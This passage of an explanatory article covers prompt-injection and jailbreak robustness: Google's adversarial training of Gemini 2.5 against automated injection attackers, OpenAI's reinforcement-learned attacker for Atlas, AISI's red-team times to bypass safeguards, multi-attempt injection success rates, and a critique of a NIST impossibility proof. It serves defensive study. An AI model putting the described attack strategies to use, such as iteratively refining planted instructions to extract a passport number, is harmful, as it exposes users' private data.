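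Google built automated attackers that write a text containing planted instructions, test it on the model, and revise it based on the response. From the texts that worked, Google generated thousands more, covering many tools and situations. Each was paired with a response that ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples, along with some reinforcement learning. This taught the model to finish the user's task instead of refusing it, which should reduce unnecessary refusals.

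They then ran the attackers again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. These are the success rates when the attacker wanted a passport number:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language, attacker sees only replies | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
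| Natural language, attacker sees probabilities | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens, attacker sees probabilities | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 47%, but it is a drop of 47 percentage points, which is slightly more than half of the successes. The training almost eliminated attacks that used random tokens but was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language. The strongest attack did not use output probabilities, so withholding them would not have stopped it.

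Against the strongest attack, the protection carried over poorly to the tool that was missing from training. The training made attacks less likely to work, but it didn't consistently increase the number of queries needed to find the best text. That number rose in one of the six comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. In the remaining comparison, the attack never succeeded.

Gemini 2.5 is also generally more capable than Gemini 2.0, which complicates the comparison. Shi and colleagues suspect the added capability helped the natural-language attacks, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. They saw no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, and the model's rating on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models. They could have missed a small loss, because they report no comparison with a Gemini 2.5 trained without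 the attacks.

A set of 1,799 prompts built to attack Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these old attacks.

Gradient masking seems to have an equivalent in language models. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences, such as filters and added instructions, against three attacks each on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 cases, an attack built for the defended model did worse than one carried over from the undefended model. They suspect that some defences gave the attacker misleading feedback without removing the weakness.

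One of the simplest defences, a warning not to reveal private information, did more than adversarial training in the hardest test. The warning is added after the text that the agent has retrieved. The strongest attack on the calendar tool succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. The warning has a drawback for users, who sometimes want an agent to share their details, for example to fill in a booking form.

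OpenAI described a similar process in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. This attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, before settling on it. The company then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work, and it had just released a version trained this way to all Atlas users. Access to the private reasoning should help OpenAI find weaknesses before others do. But the company published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

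### What it takes to attack a deployed model

Companies add other safeguards to their released models, such as classifiers that monitor conversations, so the whole system's robustness can differ greatly from the model's. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such systems before and after release, measures how long its experts need to get past their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer forbidden biology questions reliably, and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

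AISI's experts eventually succeeded against every system they had tested. Still, a system that takes a specialist seven hours to break is a real obstacle to a novice, who AISI expects would need far longer. A well-funded group would only need to pay a specialist for a day.

These figures cover two systems, tested on the subject that companies defend most heavily. Protection was often much weaker on other subjects, and some recent systems failed against basic, publicly available attacks. AISI attributes the improvement to a combination of measures, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses, so there is no way to tell how much of it comes from adversarial training.

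More capable models were not noticeably safer in a public attack competition, where scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, which fits Howe and colleagues' finding about model size.

An attacker's chances also depend on the number of attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. The model is now a year old, but the pattern matters for any agent that reads strangers' messages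 every day, because a low success rate per attempt protects the agent only if something also limits the number of attempts.

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training "an industry-standard approach", but few experts would rely on it alone. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published the second Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. They warn that developers are distributing models with advanced biological and chemical abilities even though attackers can consistently bypass their safeguards. Their priorities include better defences against prompt injection. They also added an area of research on how society can withstand misuse and failures that are not prevented.

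Models whose parameters anyone can download are harder to defend. Anyone running one can switch off the monitoring and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that others have already downloaded. Careful filtering of the training data keeps a model from learning dangerous material, and Bengio and colleagues consider it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

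### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, who also led the agency's taxonomy of attacks. NIST says the proof shows that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt, which is a much stronger claim than anything in the experiments.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes a fixed policy that blocks some set of prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. In the first version, prompts can be of any length and computation is unlimited. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

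1. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some blocked prompt. Then a program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output that prompt.
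4. This program is short. It needs a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write if n is a million. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the argument. The statement that the checker can't verify is about how short a program could output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. The policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. Some systems are also safe from every prompt, such as one that refuses everything or one that answers only questions from a fixed list of harmless ones. Neither would be much use, but a proof that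 all safeguards fail would have to rule them out, for instance by assuming that the system must answer an open-ended range of requests.

A second version of the argument covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, and it splits into two cases. In one, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement is false and the checker is right not to accept it.

NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their safeguards against whatever they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and the experiments on Gemini support it better than the proof does, since training stopped most of the old attacks while new ones still worked. Vassilev says that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and that defenders should aim to make new attacks cost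 more to find than attackers can afford.
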